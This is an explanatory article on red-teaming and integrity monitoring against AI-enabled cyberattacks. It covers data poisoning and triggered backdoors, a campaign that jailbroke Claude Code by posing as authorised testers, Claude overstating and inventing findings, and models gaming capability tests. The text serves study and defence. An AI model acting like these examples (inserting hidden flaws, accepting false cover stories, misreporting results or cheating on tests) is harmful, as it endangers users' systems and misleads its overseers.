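# Red-teaming and model integrity monitoring as defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks

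## What are red-teaming and model integrity monitoring, and what do they defend against?

Red-teaming and model integrity monitoring are defences against cyberattacks that involve artificial intelligence (AI). A red team, which may consist of people, programs or both, attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points before a real intruder does. Model integrity monitoring checks, both before a model goes into use and while it runs, that nobody has altered the model, its training data or its files without authorisation. Both methods come from ordinary computer security, but here they are applied to large AI models, which learn their behaviour from data, so reviewers cannot simply read that behaviour in code written by a programmer.

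Such a model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. Some developers offer closed models, keeping the weights private and letting customers use the model only through the developer's service. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download and modify these open-weight models. Either kind becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a program that runs code, and lets it take actions over many steps.

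### The model as tool and the model as target

An attacker can use an AI model or attack one. The first is called AI-enabled cyber offence, and it covers attacks on computer systems in which a model gives real help or acts on its own. For example, a criminal might ask a model to write malicious code, or have an AI agent search a company's network for passwords. The victim doesn't have to be using AI.

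Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that scan requests and answers for signs of abuse), monitor accounts, and restrict access to the strongest models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Because any one safeguard can fail, developers now use several at different stages, from training to monitoring after release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy as defence-in-depth.

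In the second case, the attacker secretly changes a trusted model, which harms everyone who relies on it. One method is data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides these attacks by purpose. Sabotage makes a model perform worse, which ordinary performance tests have a fair chance of detecting. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker's goals, and a subverted model can pass the same tests if they don't include its trigger.

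Red-teaming mostly defends against the misuse of models, and takes two forms. A capability test measures what a model can do for an attacker, usually with its safeguards switched off and often on a simulated network where a complete attack can run safely. A safeguard test measures how well the model's protections resist attempts to get past them. A model that does badly on the capability test may be safe to release because it can do little harm, but the safety of a highly capable model may depend entirely on its safeguards. Integrity monitoring defends against tampering by checking whether the model in use is the one its developer meant to build, and whether anything went into it without the developer's knowledge.

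One place where the two defences overlap is in protecting a model's safeguards, which tampering can remove. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was later trained on, giving users a way around the model's safety guardrails. A safeguard test therefore covers only the version tested and the inputs the testers tried. If someone later swaps the weights, or if the weights already contain a hidden trigger, a good test result is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold.

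Tampering with a model can also enable cyberattacks through the code it writes. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented scenario set in 2028, when AI agents write nearly all new software at large American technology companies. Foreign intelligence officers poison the training data of one widely used coding agent. The agent then adds subtle, exploitable flaws only when it detects signs of American software, and it adds few enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. Banks and government agencies install the results, and the developer takes nine months to find out. Tampering with one model gives the attackers a way into thousands of systems without attacking each one. The scenario is chosen to alarm, but Banerjee and Aarne judge that backdoors with simple triggers are already technically feasible.

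Red teams can also simulate this kind of attack. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that government teams try to break into the infrastructure where developers train their models, and that private security firms try to poison the models themselves.

### Integrity beside confidentiality and availability

Security specialists try to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. Confidentiality means keeping secret information from people who should not have it, integrity means keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means keeping a system working when its users need it. For an AI developer, Banerjee and Aarne illustrate a loss of confidentiality with the theft of a model's weights, a loss of integrity with a backdoor planted in a model, and a loss of availability with a flood of traffic that knocks an AI data centre offline.

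They argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Outages immediately cost developers money, so developers work hard to avoid them, and RAND, an American research institute, has already published a detailed framework for defending against theft of weights. No comparable framework for integrity existed when they made this argument. They are arguing for new government programmes, which is a reason to read the comparison with some care, but the difference in incentives is plausible because customers notice an outage at once and may never notice a backdoor.

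A security tool can flag a line that an intruder changes in a conventional program, but poisoned training examples leave no such line because their effect is spread through weights that nobody can read directly. A developer can discover that an attacker has replaced a finished model file by comparing the file with a recorded fingerprint of the original. This comparison can't detect poisoning that happened before the file was finished, so integrity monitoring also has to cover the data and the training process.

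### From war games to AI models

The "red" in red-teaming comes from a tabletop war game that a Prussian officer, Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, developed with his son and that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours from this game to the Cold War simulations that RAND ran for the US government, where red meant the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, set up red teams to assess the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar assessments.

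The official American definition still follows this military model. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group of people authorised to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organisation. The group aims to show the defenders, called the blue team, what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

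AI developers quickly took up the term "red-teaming". Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise held until then. Majumdar and colleagues complain that the term now often means hunting for bad outputs from a single finished model, whereas military and security red-teaming also questioned the plans and assumptions behind a system before anyone built it. "AI red-teaming" can also mean using AI as a tool for red-teaming. The scoping review *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) covers this use, in which AI automates the planning and execution of attacks in authorised exercises.

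Network red-teaming and AI red-teaming have grown apart. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of their literatures from an earlier review. None of the 69 papers on network red-teaming reported exploiting an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red-teaming did, but none reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that a network intruder would normally start with. Sinha and colleagues want combined teams because real attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI.

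They also point out that a programmer can often repair an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known repair. A red team's finding may therefore lead only to another layer of protection around a model that is still vulnerable.

### Offensive use of AI in practice

The threat from model misuse is no longer hypothetical, and the two best-documented bodies of evidence both come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

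In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attacks, attributes it slightly more cautiously to a "likely China nexus" actor in its *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* entry.

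The attackers had built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and passed them to several instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. To jailbreak Claude, the operators also posed as a red team, claiming to work for security firms doing authorised tests. Claude then searched networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. Humans chose the targets and approved a few steps, such as launching an exploit or moving data out of the victim's network.

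Anthropic estimated from the rate and volume of requests that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Requests peaked at several per second. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

The percentage describes only labour during the intrusions. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. He also said that a human reviewed Claude's results before the next step began, and described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, which is a large saving for the attackers but does not amount to autonomy.

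An AI can do a high share of the work without succeeding often. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions among about thirty targets, although CyberScoop reported in its opening paragraph that the group had breached at least thirty. Claude also hindered its operators by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery.

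Outsiders could check little of this. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that let other organisations find out whether the same group has attacked them. Klein answered that Anthropic shares these traces privately with its partners. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, made the more basic objection that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. Although it is unclear how much the AI added, the case shows that a capable group ran real intrusions largely through a commercial AI agent, and that the safeguards of the time did not stop it at the start or for some time afterwards.

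The second body of evidence is broader but less detailed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each account did with Claude to ATT&CK, MITRE's standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, yielding 13,873 observations.

The accounts used Claude mostly to prepare for attacks. About 560 of them, roughly two thirds, used it to help make malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a breached network. Verizon's annual data breach report, which drew on the same work, found that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget, a trade publication. Verizon's analysts added that this might be out of date by the time anyone read it.

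Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they note that better detection may explain some of the rise. The mix of techniques changed much less than the scores. Use of AI to find valid accounts inside a breached network went up 8.9% and use for phishing fell 8.6%, while the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves. An account can get a high score without a known victim, because they designed the score to show which cases deserve a defender's attention, not to predict whether an attack would succeed.

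The 832 accounts are the subset of banned accounts with enough detail to study, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a plain-language summary of the analysis. The figures therefore cannot show how common such misuse is, even on Claude. They leave out everyone Anthropic failed to catch and everyone who used another company's model, and they include no comparison with similar attackers working without AI. They do indicate that hundreds of people sought this kind of help from one developer's models within a year, mainly for familiar kinds of attack.

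Anthropic has an interest in both stories, since they advertise the power of its models and the vigilance of its staff. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports the 2025 way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, although Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable.

Some evidence now comes from attackers' own records. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) describes how security researchers found an attacker's unprotected server in June 2026, with 2,431 files on it. The files included logs of Claude Code carrying out commands while a DeepSeek model planned the attacks, and they confirmed breaches of government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and of two companies in Taiwan. One company may see only part of such a campaign. The reasoning behind these attacks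 ran on another developer's model, so Anthropic's monitoring of Claude may have had little to catch.

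## How do testers measure what a model could do for an attacker?

Testers can run capability tests before a model's release, without waiting for evidence from real attacks. They give the model a hacking task on machines they control and record how far it gets. A success is fairly easy to interpret, but a failure is harder. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, run out of budget, been without a tool it needed or stopped early, and a determined attacker could remove most of those other obstacles.

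### The steps of a test

Testers start by choosing a threat, since "hacking" covers everything from a phishing email to an attack on a power grid. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model it released in September, describes three hypothetical catastrophes: an exploit (code that turns a software flaw into unauthorised control) that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each one, OpenAI considers whether the model reduces the skill, time or money an attacker would need to find flaws, write reliable exploits, chain the steps together and keep an intrusion going. Testers cannot stage the catastrophes themselves, so their tasks measure these smaller abilities.

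A good task has a result that a program can check. In a capture-the-flag task, the solver must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. The check matters because language models report success too readily, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. A model can also get a flag by a shortcut, so ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing challenges that OpenAI uses, counts a success only if the model runs code on the target to fetch a freshly generated flag and a second AI agent confirms that it used the intended flaw.

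Next, the testers switch off the safeguards, because otherwise a refusal looks like inability. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% as graded and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, so its real ability lies somewhere between. In cybersecurity, OpenAI avoided some of this problem by testing a less restricted configuration. The exploit-writing results in its pre-release announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), come from the level of access it gives to vetted defenders, not to ordinary customers. Such results show what an attacker could do with the model after getting past the safeguards.

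Testers also need to give the model a way to act, usually a command line and the ability to run Python code. A program called a scaffold repeatedly passes the model's commands to a machine and returns the output. Testers set a budget in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the run ends when the model has used it up.

A model can solve a task on one run and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran each task five or ten times for most of the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

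Testers then have to read the transcripts, which record everything the model did. They may find that a broken tool stopped the model, or that the model reached the answer by a route nobody intended. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, the transcripts showed that early versions of Astra had worked out how many of the options were correct from the name of a variable in the test environment, and OpenAI retired the test. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Transcripts of long runs are too long to read in full, so AISI released a tool called Transect to help testers find the passages worth checking.

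The last step is to compare the model with human experts. Timing experts on a task that takes days is expensive, so testers often rely on an estimate of how long one would need. An estimate gives a sense of scale, but it is weaker evidence than having people and models attempt the same task.

### How too little effort understates ability

Testers use tools, prompts and computing budget to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

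Token budget is the easiest part to study. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models ten to a thousand times as many tokens as published tests normally allow, on five tests in software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. They also let models summarise their earlier work when their memory filled up and submit again after a wrong answer. For cybersecurity, they used existing AISI data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and on one simulated network, with up to 100 million. In those runs, the model learned whether it had finished the task but got no hints about partial progress.

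Larger budgets substantially improved performance in cybersecurity and several other fields. Newer models usually did better at the large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A small fixed budget therefore lowers scores and hides part of the difference between model generations. The cyber evidence is less controlled than the rest because it covers a different set of models and comes from outside the main experiment, so McFadyen and colleagues left it out of their analysis of feedback and repeated submissions.

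One recommendation is for testers to publish a curve of success against budget instead of a single score. The curve indicates what an attacker could achieve with a small budget or a large one. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not found the model's limit. If it flattens, the model may have reached its limit, or a cap on time or steps may have cut it off.

Models can also stop too soon on exploit-writing tasks, reporting that they have finished or that further progress is infeasible while they still have budget left. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses a test called ExploitBench to examine how the rules for continuing or ending a run affect what an agent achieves. Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) addresses the problem partly by telling the model that it "MUST NOT give up on the exploit", an instruction an attacker could easily add too.

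Testers can't try every tool, prompt and budget, so they tend to call their results lower bounds. OpenAI warns that further training, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out abilities that its own tests missed. That warning is sound for the conditions of the test, but the model could still do worse against a real company, where the conditions are different.

### From capture-the-flag tasks to simulated networks

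Early cyber tests were mostly capture-the-flag tasks, which are cheap, safe and easy to score. In April 2025 Hack The Box, a security training company, ran a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams matched the humans on the 20 easy challenges, solving 19, but humans did far better on the final, multi-step challenges.

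Models soon outgrew such tasks. Scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag set rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired the set as saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for it to distinguish them. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

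A high score on separate puzzles is weak evidence that a model could carry out a whole intrusion, in which an attacker has to connect dozens of steps across many machines and recover from mistakes. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI began to build its own tests, using simulated networks called cyber ranges, because the public tasks were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that defenders use.

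The best known of these ranges is The Last Ones. It simulates a company network with a 32-step attack path, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, and its performance was still improving with larger token budgets up to the cap of 100 million. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A pass-or-fail score would not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from models that completed very few steps.

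A later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the office part of the Cooling Tower network, so its failure gave little information about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

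Ten runs are too few to establish that an increase from 3 successes to 6 reflects a doubling of the true success rate. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and with 6 in 10, from about 26% to 88% (exact 95% intervals). The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure because every run contributes to it, including those that don't reach the end.

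The Last Ones was also an easy target in some ways. Its builders had planted the weaknesses, it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and this happened quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the exercise, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

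### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The range represents a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a Windows network split into separate parts for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated security software on the machines.

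Nobody deliberately built a route to the goal into the range. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected no public model to finish the range in 2026.

The model began on an attacker's machine that was connected to the network but had no login credentials. AISI told it to recover the password hash of the research network's main administrator account and gave it no hints. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password that can itself serve as a credential.

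In results published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly finished The Last Ones, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in several headlines refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

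The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. The result is therefore better evidence of independent problem-solving than completing The Last Ones, where the model had to find an existing route.

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that a model always succeeds. Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is p, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance of twelve successes in a row is then p¹². The lowest rate that fits the result, by the usual standard, is the one at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

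p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

The true success rate could therefore be as low as about 78% (a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound). The same calculation gives about 76% for GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes. AISI would need 59 successes in a row to raise the bound to 95%.

An attacker might not care about the difference. At a success rate of 78%, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 95% of the time, if a failed attempt did not alert anyone. The bound also covers only chance variation between runs on this one network, not how the model would do on another.

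Several conditions made the range easier to attack than it should have been. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, as capability tests require. The network had automated security software, but no security team watched it and no human or AI responded to incidents. AISI also turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which protects stored passwords, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

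The most serious problem was a router error that the reviewers missed. It let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the external machines. AISI described the starting position as "assumed compromise" in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and never solved it. But it let the models skip getting in from outside, which the test was meant to include. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and test models from both outside and inside the network.

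Lack of internet access also held the models back, and AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could each have improved the results. It says its findings should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The simulated network was also smaller and tidier than a real one, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that most companies have. Without these, it could be harder to attack, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that it may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

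### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Test results matter most when a developer has promised to act on them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and writing working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human help, in many real-world critical systems that are hardened (deliberately strengthened against attack). The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

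On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. The designation required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards during development and before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of the work while it put them in place.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the engine's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the test measures how well it writes exploits, not whether it can find flaws. A grader checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt reached the final achievement, so the score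 means that Astra reached it at least once on every flaw.

A few months earlier, almost no model could do this. Lee and Brumley tested nine agents. Four mostly stalled soon after triggering the bug. Another four, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gained some control inside the engine but seldom got much further. Only Claude Mythos Preview regularly reached the top level.

But the flaws in ExploitBench were public, and Astra may have read about them in training. This problem is called contamination, and it means the score partly measured what the model remembered. OpenAI found a clear example. It gave Astra the description and patch for a flaw from 2023, and Astra failed to write a working exploit for it. Astra then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that one to take control of the engine.

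OpenAI responded by building a second version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. On this version, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test, which it could not have memorized, and used them in its exploits. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% and treats the drop from 100% as the important finding, but some of the drop may come from the scoring. OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of full code execution, whereas the older score pooled five attempts and gave credit for partial progress.

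Another test, SRE-Bench, avoids contamination by using software that was never public. The model must figure out how 262 program files work without seeing their source code. With four tries at each file, Astra solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on two real products, a browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the released version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours by using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI has withheld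 the product names because the flaws may still be unfixed.

These two cases are the strongest evidence for the Critical designation, because the targets were real, current and hardened. But there are only two of them, and OpenAI's definition refers to "many" systems and flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI's judgement therefore went somewhat beyond its published evidence, which is defensible when underrating the model would do much more harm than guarding it too closely.

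### FrontierCyber

OpenAI also brought in Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive ability. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no set route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 34. Irregular had grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

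| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels did not predict the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Test designers evidently struggle to predict which problems will be hard for a model, so the labels are a poor measure of a model's progress. Comparing the two models on identical challenges is more reliable.

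Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. It also took control of a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised page, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but in OpenAI's own browser test, Astra escaped the sandbox of an official release. Differences in elicitation may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's attack took 41 hours in total and had web access, whereas Irregular's tests ran without the public internet. The two may also have meant different things by "hardened". Neither defines the word precisely, although the Critical threshold depends on it.

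*2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report from cursdeguvernare.ro, says that Zero Energy came three months after OpenAI's decision and that AISI considered the result support for it. The result is most relevant to OpenAI's condition about new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal, because the models received such a goal and faced a hardened network. The router error and the missing protections weaken that support but don't remove it.

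### Attacks on defended networks

None of these tests included the people or programs that detect and respond to intruders on a defended network, so the model could act conspicuously without being stopped. In a real company, a failed login or a strange connection might lead someone to cut off the machine in the first hour, so an attack that works on the twentieth try in a simulation might be stopped after the first.

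Irregular measured one related skill, evasion (the ability to stay hidden), in a smaller suite called Atomic Challenges. Astra averaged 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, while Astra scored 100% on network attack simulation and on finding and exploiting flaws. Evasion barely improved between the two models, though they differed greatly in their ability to break in. This is one company's test with few challenges, so it can't establish that evasion will keep lagging, but it is a reason not to treat a perfect score on an undefended range as a forecast for a defended one.

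The NCSC's Haigh likewise said that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Many organisations have no security team watching at night, so the test may be more realistic for them than its caveats suggest.

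A median run of 15 hours would give an alert team a chance to intervene, but only if the early steps set off an alarm, and AISI had no team in the range to test this. Public versions of the models also have safeguards that the test versions lacked, and a real attacker usually has to get into the network first. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring, automated protection of individual machines and real-time response to incidents. Zero Energy had the automated protection, but AISI has not yet tested these models against defenders who respond.

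## How do testers measure whether a model's safeguards hold?

In a safeguard test, the model's safeguards stay on, whereas the models that beat Zero Energy ran with theirs switched off. Testers assume that the model could help with an attack, and they try to find out how much of that help, if any, a user who shouldn't have it can get.

### The layers of protection

The first layer of safeguards is in the model itself, which developers train to refuse requests that their policies forbid. OpenAI also trains its models on disguised versions of those requests, so that a new disguise is less likely to work. GPT-6 Astra has a stricter setting that OpenAI can turn on for accounts it considers risky. The model then refuses most dual-use requests, meaning those that would be as useful to a defender as to an attacker. To test refusals, a red team looks for wordings that get a forbidden answer and for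 harmless requests that the model refuses.

Classifiers outside the model can block a harmful answer that its training failed to prevent. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a message concerns a sensitive part of cybersecurity or biology. If so, a larger model, the safety reasoner, compares the answer with a list of prohibited kinds of help and blocks it if the risk is high.

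With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also introduced classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. When these activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check before releasing the rest. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train separate classifiers for each one.

Testers judge a classifier by its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, and by how often it stops harmless ones. OpenAI reported that the combined system for GPT-5.6 had a recall of 80.6% on cybersecurity and 94.8% on biology. OpenAI had filled the test set with hard cases, including borderline conversations from real traffic, so neither figure estimates the share of everyday misuse that the system catches. Recall was probably lower on cybersecurity because harmful and harmless requests often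 look alike in security work.

Some attacks look harmless one message at a time, as the intrusions in the 2025 espionage campaign did, and a user can also spread the work over several sessions or accounts. Developers therefore monitor accounts as well as messages. At OpenAI, an account that reaches a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human, who might find repeated attempts to chain exploits. Anthropic's risk score for accounts, which it used in its study of 832 banned users, includes up to 35 points for the threat the user poses and up to 35 for what the model and its interface could contribute. Claude grades the user's technical sophistication from their prompts and tool use.

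To test account monitoring, a red team has to act like a malicious customer for days or weeks, spreading its work around, and record how far it gets before the developer reacts. It can't learn much about monitoring from single prompts.

Enforcement comes last, when OpenAI may block an answer, send the request to a less capable model, escalate the case or eventually ban the account. The attacker may already have received something useful by then, so testers try to measure how much. OpenAI also hires red teams to attack all the layers together, as a determined and well-funded adversary would. Testing one layer alone helps developers find faults, but they have to test the whole system to measure what an attacker would get.

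### A test from start to finish

Scale AI, an American company that tests models for AI developers, published its method for testing models for cyber misuse in November 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) starts with two documents that a red team should write before it attacks the model.

One tool is a taxonomy, a list of what the team will test. Scale's taxonomy covers eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. That makes 160 pairings, and a team without the list would probably spend most of its time on the few it found interesting.

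The other document sets the scoring rules, because two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether anything went wrong. Scale's graders score the user's request before reading the model's response, because the same prompt looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless.

Testers then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Someone who receives an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target.

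Scale combines the two scores into a severity grade of critical, high or medium. The more harmful the request, the less help it takes for the model to fail. A model answering a defensive question fails if it returns working attack code, but if the user names a victim, describing a method is enough. A working vulnerability scanner is therefore a medium finding when the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one when the user named a target.

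Testers differ in how they grade a model's answers. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* scores the harm that could follow if the user were hostile, the expertise the answer demonstrates and, separately, how much the answer would improve the user's defences. The last score lets a reviewer record explicitly that a risky answer was worth giving. Scale's severity grade doesn't include defensive benefit, though Scale does test separately for excessive refusal.

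Testers attack the model once the rules are set. Scale's graders judge each conversation as a whole, because attackers divide a job into harmless-looking pieces. If three partial answers add up to a working tool, the graders treat the model as having provided the tool. They also disregard cover stories, so when a user claims to be a professional tester or presents the request as fiction, they score the request itself. A drawback of this rule is that some users who say they are professional testers are telling the truth, and a model can't check.

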